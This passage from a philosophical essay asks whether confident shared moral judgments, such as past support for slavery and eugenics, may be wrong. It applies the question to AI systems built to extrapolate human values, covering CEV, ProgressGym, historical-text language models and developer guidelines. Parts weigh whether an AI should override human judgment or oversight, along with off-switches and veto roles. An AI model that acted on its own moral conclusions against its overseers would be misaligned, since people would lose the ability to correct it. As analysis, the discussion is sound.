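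A fairer test would use cases the rule was not designed to fit, including some where the reformers were wrong. Supporters of eugenics, the movement to improve the population by controlling who had children, included scientists, doctors and campaigners for women's rights, and saw themselves as progressive. The campaign to prohibit alcohol shared members with the campaign against slavery. Garrison, for example, edited a temperance newspaper before he founded *The Liberator*. The United States banned the sale of alcohol nationally in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933.

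The table shows whether each criterion, applied by someone living at the time, would have counted against the view most people now reject.

| Rule | Slavery | Denying women the vote | Forced sterilisation | National prohibition of alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No factual error | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
| Appiah's signs | Yes, but less clearly after 1830 | Partly | No | No |
| Affected people take part | Yes | Only a little at first | Yes | Unclear |
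| A few general principles | Depends on the principle | Depends on the principle | Depends on the principle | Depends on the principle |
| No filter | Left to reflection | Left to reflection | Left to reflection | Left to reflection |

Appiah's signs do worst on the new cases. By 1910 Americans had heard the arguments against alcohol for most of a century. Drinkers appealed to custom, brewers appealed to jobs and tax revenue, and men in saloons had reason to avoid thinking about the families of drunkards. The signs therefore suggested that later generations would condemn drinking. A eugenicist could have used them in the same way, by saying that society let "unfit" people have children, that his opponents relied on religion and tradition, and that few of them had ever visited an institution.

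The rule against factual error could have done more against eugenics than it did. Many eugenicists believed that a single gene caused "feeble-mindedness" in people who inherited it from both parents. Even if they were right, most copies of the gene would be in healthy people who had inherited it from only one parent, and sterilising the affected people would not remove those copies. If the gene starts at frequency *q* and no affected person has children, then:

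*frequency after n generations = q ÷ (1 + nq)*

With one person in 100 affected, *q* is 0.1, and reducing the proportion affected to one in 1,000 takes about 22 generations. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917, ten years before the Supreme Court ruled against Carrie Buck. But the statistician Ronald Fisher, who favoured eugenics, replied in 1924 that the reduction in the first generation would be worth having. More accurate calculations could not settle whether the state was entitled to operate on people to achieve that reduction.

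General principles supported both sides of these disputes. Holmes justified compulsory sterilisation by the principle behind compulsory vaccination, but the principle that everyone has a right over their own body would have forbidden it. Reformers who wanted to reduce suffering had a serious case for prohibiting alcohol, while Mill argued against prohibition in *On Liberty* (1859) on the principle that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others.

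The criterion of including the people affected has the best record in the table, though its result on slavery should count for little, because Anderson developed her view by studying abolition. Sterilisation is better evidence, because it is hard to imagine a Virginia board treating the operation as a small sacrifice if inmates like Carrie Buck had been able to take part as equals. The criterion gives no clear answer on alcohol, because the people affected disagreed. Drinkers wanted to drink, and many women who lived with drunken men wanted the saloons closed. The verdict on prohibition is also less secure than the others. Alcohol still kills more than two million people a year worldwide, and later generations may decide that the prohibitionists were right about more than people now admit.

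## How likely is it that a confident judgment shared today is wrong?

Later generations may overturn today's verdict on alcohol, as well as verdicts that hardly anyone now questions. The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that people in the West are probably committing some wrong on the scale of slavery without knowing it. He uses "moral catastrophe" to mean a wrong closer to death or slavery than to insult, with something like a million victims a year, for which much of society shares the blame. By that standard, Americans who owned no slaves but wore cotton that slaves had picked took part in a moral catastrophe.

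### Williams's two arguments

Williams argues by induction from history. He doubts that anyone can name a society other than our own that did not oppress people for something like their race, sex or religion, did not fight unnecessary wars or exploit foreigners, and did not allow torture. Many of the people responsible thought they were acting well. The Romans called themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Williams thinks people today are in much the same position and probably have their own blind spots.

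He admits that he is not a historian and that his claim about sincerity is largely an impression. The record on slavery only partly supports that claim. Patrick Henry kept slaves even though he knew slavery was wrong. Bishop Hopkins and Justice Bradley are better examples of sincere error, since both seem to have believed what they wrote.

Even if the argument succeeds, we learn more from it about whole societies than about single judgments. A Virginian in 1800 also believed that murder, theft and perjury were wrong and that parents should feed their children. If every society held 1,000 moral beliefs and got 990 of them right, most societies could still have been gravely wrong about something with an error rate of 1 per cent.

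The disjunctive argument needs less history. Williams asks readers to imagine that every cause they support has won, and then to count the ways in which society could still be badly wrong. If each of *n* practices has a chance *q* of being gravely wrong, and the practices are independent of each other, then:

*chance that at least one practice is wrong = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

Suppose someone thinks each of twenty practices has only a 3 per cent chance of being gravely wrong. They should then put the chance that at least one is wrong at about 46 per cent. Williams's example has fifteen practices at 5 per cent each, which gives about 54 per cent. But the result depends heavily on the chance assigned to each practice, which nobody can measure. With twenty practices, the result is 18 per cent if that chance is 1 per cent and 88 per cent if it is 10 per cent. The argument does show that a person can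 be confident about each practice without being entitled to be confident that none of them is wrong.

### Some candidates

Williams names several practices that could turn out to be catastrophes. If human foetuses have the same right to life as adults, he says, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year for decades. Defenders of abortion rights answer that a foetus, at least early in pregnancy, is not yet a person. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that even a person has no right to use someone else's body to stay alive. Williams adds that if foetuses have no moral standing, a culture that teaches women to continue accidental pregnancies may be disrupting a million lives a year for no good reason.

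Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. Williams says this would be a catastrophe if the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness and a pig is even a hundredth as conscious as a person. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended the opposing view that morality resembles an agreement between rational agents and gives animals no direct rights. Other defenders of farming grant that animal suffering matters and say that farmers can prevent most of it.

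Williams estimates that at least one and a half million American prisoners would be free if the country imprisoned people at the same rate as Britain, Canada or Mexico. Supporters of long sentences reply that the United States has more deadly violence than Britain or Canada, and that prison protects potential victims. Williams also mentions more than a billion desperately poor or oppressed people whom rich countries could do much more to help. Defenders of current aid levels say that governments owe more to their own citizens, and the economist Angus Deaton argues that large aid payments can make governments in poor countries less accountable to their people.

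People already argue about all of these practices, so none of them has the near-universal acceptance that slavery once had. Williams allows that the real error may be one that nobody has raised. His example is that each half of a human brain may have its own mind, and one may be the other's slave.

### Are people today better placed?

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) finds the inductive argument more vulnerable in its premise that the present resembles the past. People today know much more about biology and psychology than the Romans did, and in most countries women and the descendants of slaves can vote. Williams replies that it would be "un-Copernican" to assume that our generation has finally reached the true values. He expects that the first generation to get everything right will have parents who got nearly everything right, and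 his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

Williams's reply works well against anyone who thinks that people today make no grave moral errors, but it does little against a critic who claims only that such errors are rarer than they were. The weaker claim is plausible where the people affected by a practice can now vote, sue and publish, but much less plausible for animals, foetuses and future generations, who can do none of these things. If moral opinion improved mainly because powerful people had to listen to those they had wronged, we should expect the remaining errors to concern those who still cannot speak for themselves.

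Moral opinion can also get worse. An essay on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out that the Atlantic slave trade, the Holocaust and the atrocities under Stalin and Mao were new evils that new ideologies and means of organisation helped create. Linch (2019) summarises Williams's paper in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)*, but disagrees with its emphasis on rapid change in a comment added in 2021. Linch is at least as worried that a society will do horrifying new things in the name of good.

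### Errors chosen with hindsight

Anyone who lists the great moral errors of history picks them from questions on which opinion later changed. The list leaves out the many judgments that lasted, so it exaggerates how often shared judgments are wrong. A fairer method would be to choose a year, write down what nearly everyone believed then, and only afterwards check which of those beliefs people still accept. This would be hard, because writers seldom record what nobody disputes.

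Hindsight also has an opposite effect. If people in 1800 and people today share an error, it doesn't appear on the list, because nobody has recognised it yet. We can't tell which effect is larger.

A contributor to the magazine The Philosopher raises a more radical difficulty by asking how we can be sure that slavery was wrong if induction shows that moral opinions change in unforeseen ways. The inductive argument seems to undermine its own evidence, since the judgment that slavery was wrong is itself a present moral opinion. But giving up that judgment would not show that today's consensus is reliable. If slavery was acceptable, then nearly everyone alive today is badly mistaken about it, and Williams is right that a whole society can be confident and wrong.

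### Practices that stand or fall together

The figure of 46 per cent is based on the assumption that the twenty practices are independent, and Linch notes that Williams makes the same assumption. But several practices may depend on one belief, such as the belief that only human beings have full moral standing. Suppose that the twenty practices form four groups of five, and that all five in a group are wrong if the belief behind them is false. If each belief has a 3 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one practice is wrong falls to about 11 per cent, but any error then affects at least five practices. The expected number of wrong practices is 0.6 either way.

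Williams thinks his figures are conservative, partly because many possible errors exclude each other. For example, a state cannot punish the same crime both too harshly and too leniently. He is right that this raises the chance of at least one error, but the increase is small. If the twenty possible errors form ten opposed pairs that are otherwise independent, the increase is less than one percentage point. Shared beliefs could lower the chance by much more than that.

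### What passing the filter adds

A defender of Rawls could say that all these figures concern judgments in general, and that the ones that meet his conditions should do better. Let *p* be the share of judgments that are wrong, *f* the chance that the conditions admit a wrong judgment, and *s* the chance that they admit a right one. Then:

*share wrong among admitted judgments = pf ÷ (pf + (1 − p)s)*

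Suppose that 100 of 1,000 judgments are wrong, and that 80 per cent of the right ones, or 720, pass the criteria. If 70 per cent of the wrong ones also pass, 70 of the 790 judgments that pass are wrong, or about 8.9 per cent. If only 20 per cent of the wrong ones pass, 20 of 740 are wrong, or about 2.7 per cent. The table shows other values, all with *s* at 80 per cent.

| Chance that a wrong judgment passes (*f*) | Share wrong after filtering, if 10% were wrong before | Share wrong after filtering, if 30% were wrong before |
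|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| 70% | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 32.5% |

The formula restates the odds rule given earlier for any filter, so only the ratio of *s* to *f* matters. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that several checks each multiply the odds in turn only if each draws on new evidence. Rawls's three conditions may not, because a man who lives comfortably among people who agree with him is likely to be both calm and confident for the same reason.

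The historical cases give a rough estimate of the ratio of *f* to *s*. If only direct interests count, three of the ten wrong judgments compared earlier clearly met all three conditions, and two more may have. Of the three right judgments, one clearly met them and one more may have. Wrong judgments therefore met the conditions between 75 and 90 per cent as often as right ones. If *s* is 80 per cent, *f* is 60 to 72 per cent, which is close to the first example. On these numbers, meeting the conditions lowers the risk of error from 10 per cent to about 8 or 9 per cent.

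That estimate deserves little weight. Even if the ten wrong judgments were a random sample, three passes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The sample isn't random, because the cases are famous and well documented, and some, like Lydia's, were included to show a particular weakness in the conditions. If diffuse interests counted, none of the ten would clearly pass and the filter would look much better, but almost everyone has some diffuse interest in how their society works.

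Opinion polls suggest that *f* and *s* may differ less than the famous cases imply. In Gallup's 1937 poll about a woman president, nearly everyone gave a definite answer. Few people on either side can have been frightened by the question, and few had anything immediate to gain from their answer. The conditions would probably have admitted answers from both sides at nearly the same rate, leaving the proportion of wrong answers almost unchanged.

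*p* is at least as uncertain, because it depends on which judgments we count. It must be tiny for judgments like "it is wrong to kill a neighbour for his money". But the history of slavery suggests that *p* is much higher for judgments that some long-established treatment of a group that has no say in it is acceptable. For these, the 30 per cent in the last column of the table would not be absurd.

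The filter also applies to the twenty practices. Suppose that the judgment in favour of each one meets Rawls's conditions and that the practices are independent. The chance that at least one is wrong then falls from 46 per cent to about 41 per cent if *f* is 70 per cent, and to about 14 per cent if *f* is 20 per cent.

### Why a million believers may count as three

People often trust a judgment more because many others share it. The French philosopher Condorcet gave a mathematical reason for this in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and the members' errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

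People's errors are seldom independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence, concepts or teachers. Secret ballots do not prevent this. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four kinds of independence and argue that which one applies depends on how people interact and what evidence they share.

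If *r* is the correlation between any two people's chances of being right, then *n* of them count as this many independent judges:

*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)*

If the correlation *r* between judges is 0.3, 1,000 judges count as about 3.3 independent judges. A million judges also count as about 3.3, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*.

In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) models such a correlation by supposing that everyone sometimes copies an opinion leader who is no wiser than they are, and otherwise judges alone. The correlation is then the square of the chance of copying, so a correlation of 0.3 means that each person copies the leader about 55 per cent of the time. Copying this often may not be unusual. According to the Prindle Institute (2020), people will switch sides on a policy if a researcher changes who they are told supports it. Much less copying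 is enough to remove the guarantee that large majorities approach certainty. If each person alone is right 65 per cent of the time, Karge's result provides that guarantee only when people copy less than about 23 per cent of the time, a correlation of about 0.05.

Aksu points out that the effective number measures how much the share of votes varies by chance, not the probability that the majority is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports that groups with the same correlations between members can have very different chances of a correct majority. It also describes work by Krishna Ladha, who found conditions under which a majority of correlated voters still does better than the average voter.

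The answer depends mostly on whether shared circumstances can make people more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose that on three questions in four the circumstances are favourable, and each person has an 80 per cent chance of being right. On the fourth they are misleading, and each person has only a 20 per cent chance. People are then right 65 per cent of the time on average, with a correlation of about 0.3 between one person's being right and another's. In a very large group, the majority is right on three questions in four. About 80 per cent of people agree on every question, so the size of the majority does not show which questions were misleading. Aksu proves more generally that a large enough majority is almost always right if shared circumstances never push people below an even chance of being right, but that if they can, adding voters does not remove the error.

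Charleston in 1835 was probably a misleading case of this kind. White people there read the same newspapers, heard similar sermons and seldom received abolitionist mail. The agreement of another thousand white residents would have added almost no evidence that slavery was acceptable. One judge whose errors had unrelated causes would have added about one to the effective number of independent judges, far more than another million people with the same upbringing would have added.

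The same reasoning applies to today's verdict on slavery. Billions of people reject slavery, but many of them learned to do so from similar schoolbooks and laws, so their number adds little evidence that they are right. The agreement of Gregory of Nyssa, Equiano and Bentham is stronger evidence because they came to condemn slavery in different ways. Gregory argued from scripture in the fourth century, Equiano had been a slave, and Bentham reasoned from the greatest happiness principle.

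## What follows for an AI system built to extrapolate present values?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, like Evan Williams, infers from practices such as slavery and public torture that people today very probably hold some gravely mistaken moral beliefs too. He argues that if someone gave a very powerful AI today's moral convictions as its permanent goal, people might never be able to correct the mistakes.

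In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine that Archimedes had built a long-lasting mind and fixed in it the moral code of ancient Greece, which permitted slavery. They say that letting the code change at random would not have helped, because the Greeks could not have improved their ethics by rolling dice. The machine would have needed a way to improve its values, and extrapolated volition is the best-known proposal for how to do that.

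### What Yudkowsky proposed

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He decides to take box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A helpful machine should act on his volition.

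For moral questions the machine has to predict the effect of larger changes. It works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together", meaning they had gone on learning from one another. In another example, Fred says Steve has to die because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve and has made up the reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to stop hating people one day. The machine can detect all this in Fred's mind. It predicts that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so it does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

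Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how far such a prediction has moved from the actual person. At short distance, people would readily agree with the result if someone explained it to them. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance they would find the result incomprehensible. The machine then looks for agreement among everyone's volitions, taking into account how strong and consistent a wish is as well as how many people hold it. A strong and consistent wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.

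Slavery is one of his reasons for going so far beyond what people want now. He asks whether we will look like barbarians to people only a few years ahead of us. He wants the machine to look far enough ahead to find ordinary practices that will one day horrify people as slavery does now. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He also refuses to write a list of rights into the machine, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong.

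The procedure is meant only as a starting point. Its main task is to find out what procedure people would prefer, and it could then rewrite itself or shut down. Yudkowsky notes in the essay that the proposal was out of date within two days, and that he no longer regards the rules for weighing agreement as essential to it.

The proposal has no equivalent of Rawls's three conditions. Yudkowsky dislikes the idea of giving wiser or kinder people more weight, and he thinks programmers who chose the criteria for wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy. He proposes instead that each person's volition include only the desires that person would want it to include.

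### Running it on slaveholders

Suppose someone in South Carolina in 1830 had built such a machine and applied it only to the state's slaveholders. People discussing the proposal online have given two answers about what would have resulted.

Optimists say that support for slavery would have disappeared under extrapolation. They argue that it could have survived only if the facts justified ranking the races, or if slaveholders' basic standards of reasoning were radically unlike ours. The facts don't justify such a ranking, and if the standards had been so different, it would be hard to explain how whole societies stopped defending slavery within a few generations.

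Pessimists reply that a slaveholder may have held the superiority of white people as a basic value, one he did not derive from anything else. If so, learning more facts would not change it, and an extrapolation from his values would keep it. They also point to Roman freedmen, who seem to have accepted slavery after living through it.

The optimists' argument from speed is weak. White southerners gave up slavery after losing a war, and racial segregation by law lasted into the 1960s, so evidently many of them went on ranking the races after slavery ended. The argument also doesn't account for people who reason as we do from different starting points, like the invented minister of 1835, who could consistently end up accepting either reformed slavery or abolition. The pessimists' example of a Roman freedman is inconclusive too, because he had experienced slavery but had not heard the next eighteen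 centuries of argument about it.

Patrick Henry is the easiest person to apply the procedure to, because he condemned slavery but kept his slaves. His decision already differed from his volition, as Fred's did, and a machine acting on his volition would presumably have freed the slaves. Jefferson suspected that Black people had inferior abilities, and better knowledge would have corrected him.

Calhoun's case resembles Fred's plan to kill Steve. If Calhoun believed in slavery because it made him rich, but also thought profit was a bad reason for a moral belief, the machine could discard his belief in slavery. It would exclude only judgments that people actually hold because of their stake in the matter, as Rechnitzer and Schmidt propose for the disinterest condition, so it could keep an enslaved woman's judgment that slavery is wrong.

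Bishop Hopkins is a harder case because he said he had submitted his feelings against slavery to the Bible. If he wished to be a more obedient Christian, a machine that made him more like the person he wished to be might have strengthened his defence of slavery. We can't know whether better biblical scholarship would have changed his reading.

So extrapolating only slaveholders' values would probably have removed much of the support for slavery. Whether it would have removed all of it depends on how many slaveholders were like Hopkins and on which changes the machine made first.

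### Whose volition counts?

Yudkowsky would include everyone alive in the extrapolation. In 1830 enslaved people were about 54 per cent of South Carolina's population, so a machine that counted everyone there would have started with a majority who had good reason to reject slavery.

But in the whole United States they were about 16 per cent. Yudkowsky considers a world in which only 20 per cent of people would turn out to care about fairness, and admits that the other 80 per cent might vote to exclude them. He would not add a rule against this, because he thinks adjusting the procedure to get a particular result would defeat its purpose.

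His reason for hope is that some wishes add up and others cancel. Two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, so their wishes cancel. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well, so their wishes reinforce each other. This argument works less well for slavery. Planters in Carolina, Cuba and Brazil all wanted to keep their own slaves and did not object to the others keeping theirs, so their wishes would not have cancelled.

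The builder in 1830 would also have had to decide that slaves belonged in the calculation. Yudkowsky faces a similar decision about chimpanzees. He would start with human beings and let their extrapolated volitions determine whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. A South Carolinian could have used the same design, starting with citizens and letting them decide about slaves. The result would then have depended on the slaveholders' extrapolated volitions after all.

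To choose such starting points, Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future, and then follows that advice himself. He thinks the terrorists would tell him to include the whole world, since they could not persuade him to include only Muslims. A slaveholder could likewise imagine advising an abolitionist programmer. He would certainly tell the abolitionist to count white southerners. He might say "count everyone", which would commit him to counting his slaves, but he could also say "count every citizen" and notice nothing wrong. The exercise protects people against their enemies' prejudices, but enslaved people were not among the enemies whose advice the slaveholder was imagining.

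### Sending a method to Archimedes

Yudkowsky's *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007) imagines a telephone to Archimedes that transmits the way of thinking behind the caller's words instead of the words themselves. Archimedes hears whatever that way of thinking would have produced in his own time. If a caller says that women should vote because everyone now believes it, Archimedes hears the accepted wisdom of Syracuse, which is to install a virtuous tyrant. If the caller prepares a careful argument for equality, Archimedes hears an equally careful one for the privileges of rich male landowners, because the caller chose the conclusion first and looked for reasons afterwards.

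Looking for reasons against slavery therefore cannot explain how anyone first turned against it. "If you know your desired moral destination, you are already there," Yudkowsky writes. But a caller who has seriously questioned today's scientific method could describe those doubts, and Archimedes would hear doubts about deferring to authority. Archimedes hears something surprising only if the caller says something surprising. One reader offered to talk to Archimedes about the rights of plants. Another objected that the device makes no sense, because nothing determines which ancient idea corresponds to a modern one.

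That objection is fair if someone wants exact translations, but the device still works as a rough test of advice. "Start from the moral judgments you are surest of" would have led Archimedes to start from the acceptance of slavery. "Listen to the people affected" would do no better if the caller were only repeating a slogan everyone around him approved of. It might work if he had sought out people he used to ignore and changed his mind because of what they said.

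Designers of an AI are in the caller's position. If they train it to condemn slavery, they pass on a conclusion they already hold, just as designers in 1750 would have passed on their own view of slavery. To pass on a method for reaching conclusions, they would need to see how the AI handles questions they are unsure about.

### Learning moral progress from old texts

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, try to learn the method from history. They worry about value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later correction is very unlikely. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, so the models absorb whatever errors the raters share. Millions of users then talk to the models and may pick up the same errors.

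A simple model, with invented numbers, shows when this would stop moral change. Suppose that everyone approves of some practice at first, and that 10 per cent of those who approve turn against it each decade. Critics become a majority after seven decades. Now suppose that everyone also uses an assistant trained to share the majority's view, and that it wins back a fixed share of the critics each decade. In the long run:

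*share of critics = rate of turning against ÷ (rate of turning against + rate of winning back)*

If the assistant wins back 5 per cent of the critics each decade, they still become a majority, but two decades later than they would without it. If it wins back 15 per cent, the critics' share never rises above 40 per cent, and the assistant never changes its view because the majority view it copies never changes. The outcome depends on whether the assistant wins critics back as fast as they appear, and nobody knows how close present systems are to doing that.

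To study this, Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. They trained two versions of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on text from each of the nine centuries. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of the past. To measure how similar two models' values are, they question each model about moral dilemmas, values and views of the world, and summarise its answers as 19 numbers.

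They then set an AI three tasks:

- In PG-Follow, the AI has to keep its values close to those of each century as the centuries pass.
- In PG-Predict, it sees evidence of people's values up to a given century and has to come close to the values of later ones.
- In PG-Coevolve, the historical model also learns from the AI's answers, as users might. The score depends on whether the two together move towards later values or stay behind.

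The researchers provide two kinds of baseline method, one that keeps updating as values change and one that projects the change forward. They take the results as evidence that the problem is tractable.

An AI that succeeded perfectly at PG-Follow in 1750 would have accepted slavery. ProgressGym accounts for this by treating following as only a first requirement. PG-Predict's scoring contains a moral assumption, because it gives more weight to similarity to later centuries. For each century, the scorer takes the AI's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up these figures. Suppose an AI's similarity to three successive centuries is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. It scores 0.9 three times, or 2.7. An AI with the same figures in reverse scores 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5, or 2.0.

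The benchmark therefore treats later values as better, and those of the twenty-first century as best. This gives the right answer on slavery, but if people today share a grave error, an AI would lose points for avoiding it. The benchmark can measure how well a method would have brought someone in 1750 to our present values, but not whether the same method would improve on them.

The texts also limit what anyone can learn from these models. More than 99 per cent are in English, and about two-thirds by length come from a collection of legal documents. Courts and legislatures in slave societies wrote a great deal, and enslaved people had almost no part in it. Llama 3 had also been trained on modern internet text before the researchers trained it on any old books, so even the thirteenth-century model started with some information about how the argument over slavery ended.

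### Models that have read only old books

Other groups avoid that last problem by training models from scratch. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) describes Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained only on English text from before 1931. A sample answer about calling on a lady fits the manners of the period, advising a gentleman to send up his card and to visit no more than once a fortnight in winter. According to daily.dev, researchers at the University of Zurich have built a family of smaller models called Ranke-4B, whose training texts end in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946. An even smaller model, *GPT-1900 (D26, 22B tokens)*, was trained on no text written after the nineteenth century.

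These dates suit women's rights better than slavery. In 1913 women could not vote in British parliamentary elections or in most American states, so researchers could ask the 1913 and 1946 versions of Ranke-4B the same questions about suffrage and compare the answers. Talkie's training texts end six years before Gallup first asked Americans about a woman president. If Talkie's answers to that question were close to the public's in 1937, that would be some evidence that it can stand in for people of the time. Talkie's makers have also trained a model of identical design on modern text, as talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* explains. Any difference between the two models' moral answers would probably come from their training texts.

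There are two complications. To improve the version of Talkie that answers questions, its makers had another language model judge its replies. If that judge was a modern model, some of its outlook may have passed into Talkie. Print also leaves most people out. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* finds that Talkie's characters tend to be physicians, journalists and gentlemen, with a surprising emphasis on London, and expresses the hope that later work will recover the voices of women and others whom publishers excluded. A model like this can show what people with a public voice agreed on, but it is a poor guide to what everyone else thought.

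According to the programmer Simon Willison, Talkie's makers cite a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained only on text written up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The moral counterpart, and the nearest thing to an experiment on the slaveholder case, would be to train a model on text from before the abolition movement, let it reflect without a time limit, and see whether it came to condemn slavery.

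This test would not be fair for any of the models above, because their training data includes abolitionist writing and they could condemn slavery by repeating it. A fair test needs a model trained only on texts from before about 1750, and there are not many. The largest collection of early printed books in ProgressGym has roughly 7 billion characters, or perhaps 1.7 billion tokens (word fragments). GPT-1900 was trained on 22 billion tokens and is still tiny by current standards. A model trained on so little text might fail because it reasons badly, and its failure would not show whether better reasoning would have been enough.

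### What developers tell today's models

No company has built anything like Yudkowsky's machine. Developers mostly train models using a combination of people's ratings and written principles. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) point out that the ratings reward answers that fit contemporary norms. They add that this changes which patterns a model tends to express but doesn't remove the coercive ones it has learned from the human record. They also think a universally moral AI is an ill-defined goal, because human morality is plural and depends on history. Yudkowsky can accept part of this, since he says the machine may find that humanity wants nothing coherent and should then stop.

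In a 2025 paper, the philosopher Matthew Brophy recommends wide reflective equilibrium as a model for this work. He argues that training on written principles already resembles it, but that developers usually use the principles to correct the model's answers and seldom revise the principles in light of those answers. If he is right, the training lacks the half of Rawls's method needed to correct a wrong principle.

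In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that it doesn't want Claude's ethics to be limited by the company's mistakes or by those of the wider society. Where Claude sees further than people do, it should try to persuade them by legitimate argument. In its behaviour, however, Claude should keep a strong default towards conventional norms and treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. It should also not undermine human oversight, because nobody can yet verify whether an AI's values are good.

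Under rules like these, a machine in Charleston in 1837 could have argued with planters about slavery but would not have helped a slave escape. Its position would have been a little like that of Judge Ruffin, who enforced his own rule even though he thought it morally repugnant. It is also unclear which shared values would have guided the machine, since white Charlestonians agreed that cruelty and exploitation were wrong and, just as firmly, that abolitionists were fanatics.

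A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains a simpler rule. Models should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong, and describe several perspectives on more controversial questions. This is sensible advice for a chatbot, but it is the kind of conclusion the chronophone would not transmit. A company in slaveholding Charleston with the same policy would have had its machine condemn whatever white residents agreed was wrong, and treat slavery as a controversial question at most.

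### Comparing the designs

The table applies four possible designs to South Carolina in 1830. A real system could combine them.

| Design | Likely effect on slavery | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Admit only judgments that meet Rawls's conditions | Removes most planters' judgments, and those of the slaves as well | Nearly everyone in the state had a stake |
| Admit every judgment and weigh it | Keeps the slaves' judgments and discounts those that profit explains | Someone has to choose the weights |
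| Include everyone affected as an equal | Makes opponents of slavery the majority | Someone has to decide who counts |
| Keep the result open to revision | Leaves slavery in place until opinion changes | The slaves bear the cost of waiting |

Weighing judgments seems better than filtering them, as Knight's example of the ten weakly held judgments suggests. A machine that could detect why people hold their beliefs could set the weights more accurately than Rawls's conditions allow. But nobody knows how to build such a machine, and until someone does, the designers' opinions will influence the weights.

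The criterion of including the people affected would have helped slaves the most, and it can be applied without knowing what anyone is thinking. Today it is hardest to apply to animals and future generations, because someone else has to speak for them. An AI that spoke for them might simply repeat what its developers believe.

Of the four designs, only keeping the result revisable helps with errors nobody has yet thought of. It is also fragile, because in the simple model of lock-in, opinion gets stuck even though no one is forbidden to change their mind. A developer who wanted revision to remain a real possibility would have to check that the system was not persuading critics to return to the prevailing view as fast as they appeared.

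### When the machine is wrong and we are right

A system that can overturn confident moral judgments may overturn some that are correct. Suppose that people today share 1,000 confident moral judgments, 50 of which are wrong. A system identifies 40 of the 50 but also rejects 5 per cent of the 950 correct ones, which is about 48. More than half of the 88 changes it recommends would make things worse. For nine in ten of its changes to be improvements, it would have to find the same 40 errors while rejecting no more than about one in 200 of the correct judgments.

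People are equally confident about all 1,000 judgments, so they could not easily tell the two kinds of change apart. They would refuse all 88 changes, including the 40 they needed, if they trusted their own convictions, and accept them all if they trusted the machine.

Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by marriages between Black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led to them. He concludes that something about a good future is bound to horrify us, so horror alone does not show that the machine has failed, although a future in which it has failed would horrify us too.

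He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also stop the machine but not adjust its conclusions: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." In Charleston in 1835, the role of judge might well have gone to someone like Thornwell, who was learned and considered himself humane. Thornwell would probably have rejected a society without masters.

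A machine built in 1910 to extend the trends of its day might have recommended eugenic sterilisation of people like Carrie Buck on a scale no state ever attempted, so a veto would have served people better then. American sterilisation programmes went through boards and courts one patient at a time, and critics had decades to discredit them. Sornette and colleagues argue that very capable AI would remove the delays that have so far let societies survive their inconsistent values.

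One compromise is to let the machine act only on what Yudkowsky calls short- or medium-distance conclusions, which people would accept after hearing the reasons, and to have it give those reasons first. Yudkowsky opposes this because he fears that people would stop working out their own philosophy, and he wants a machine that "will shut up and help". His worry is reasonable, but without the reasons nobody could tell the 40 good changes from the 48 bad ones. With them, people could at least check the factual claims and look for agreement among critics who had reasoned in different ways.

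They could also try a change on a small scale before applying it everywhere. A trial of emancipation in one county might have changed the 1835 minister's mind. But about two million people were enslaved in the United States in 1830, and a ten-year trial would have kept nearly all of them in slavery until it ended.
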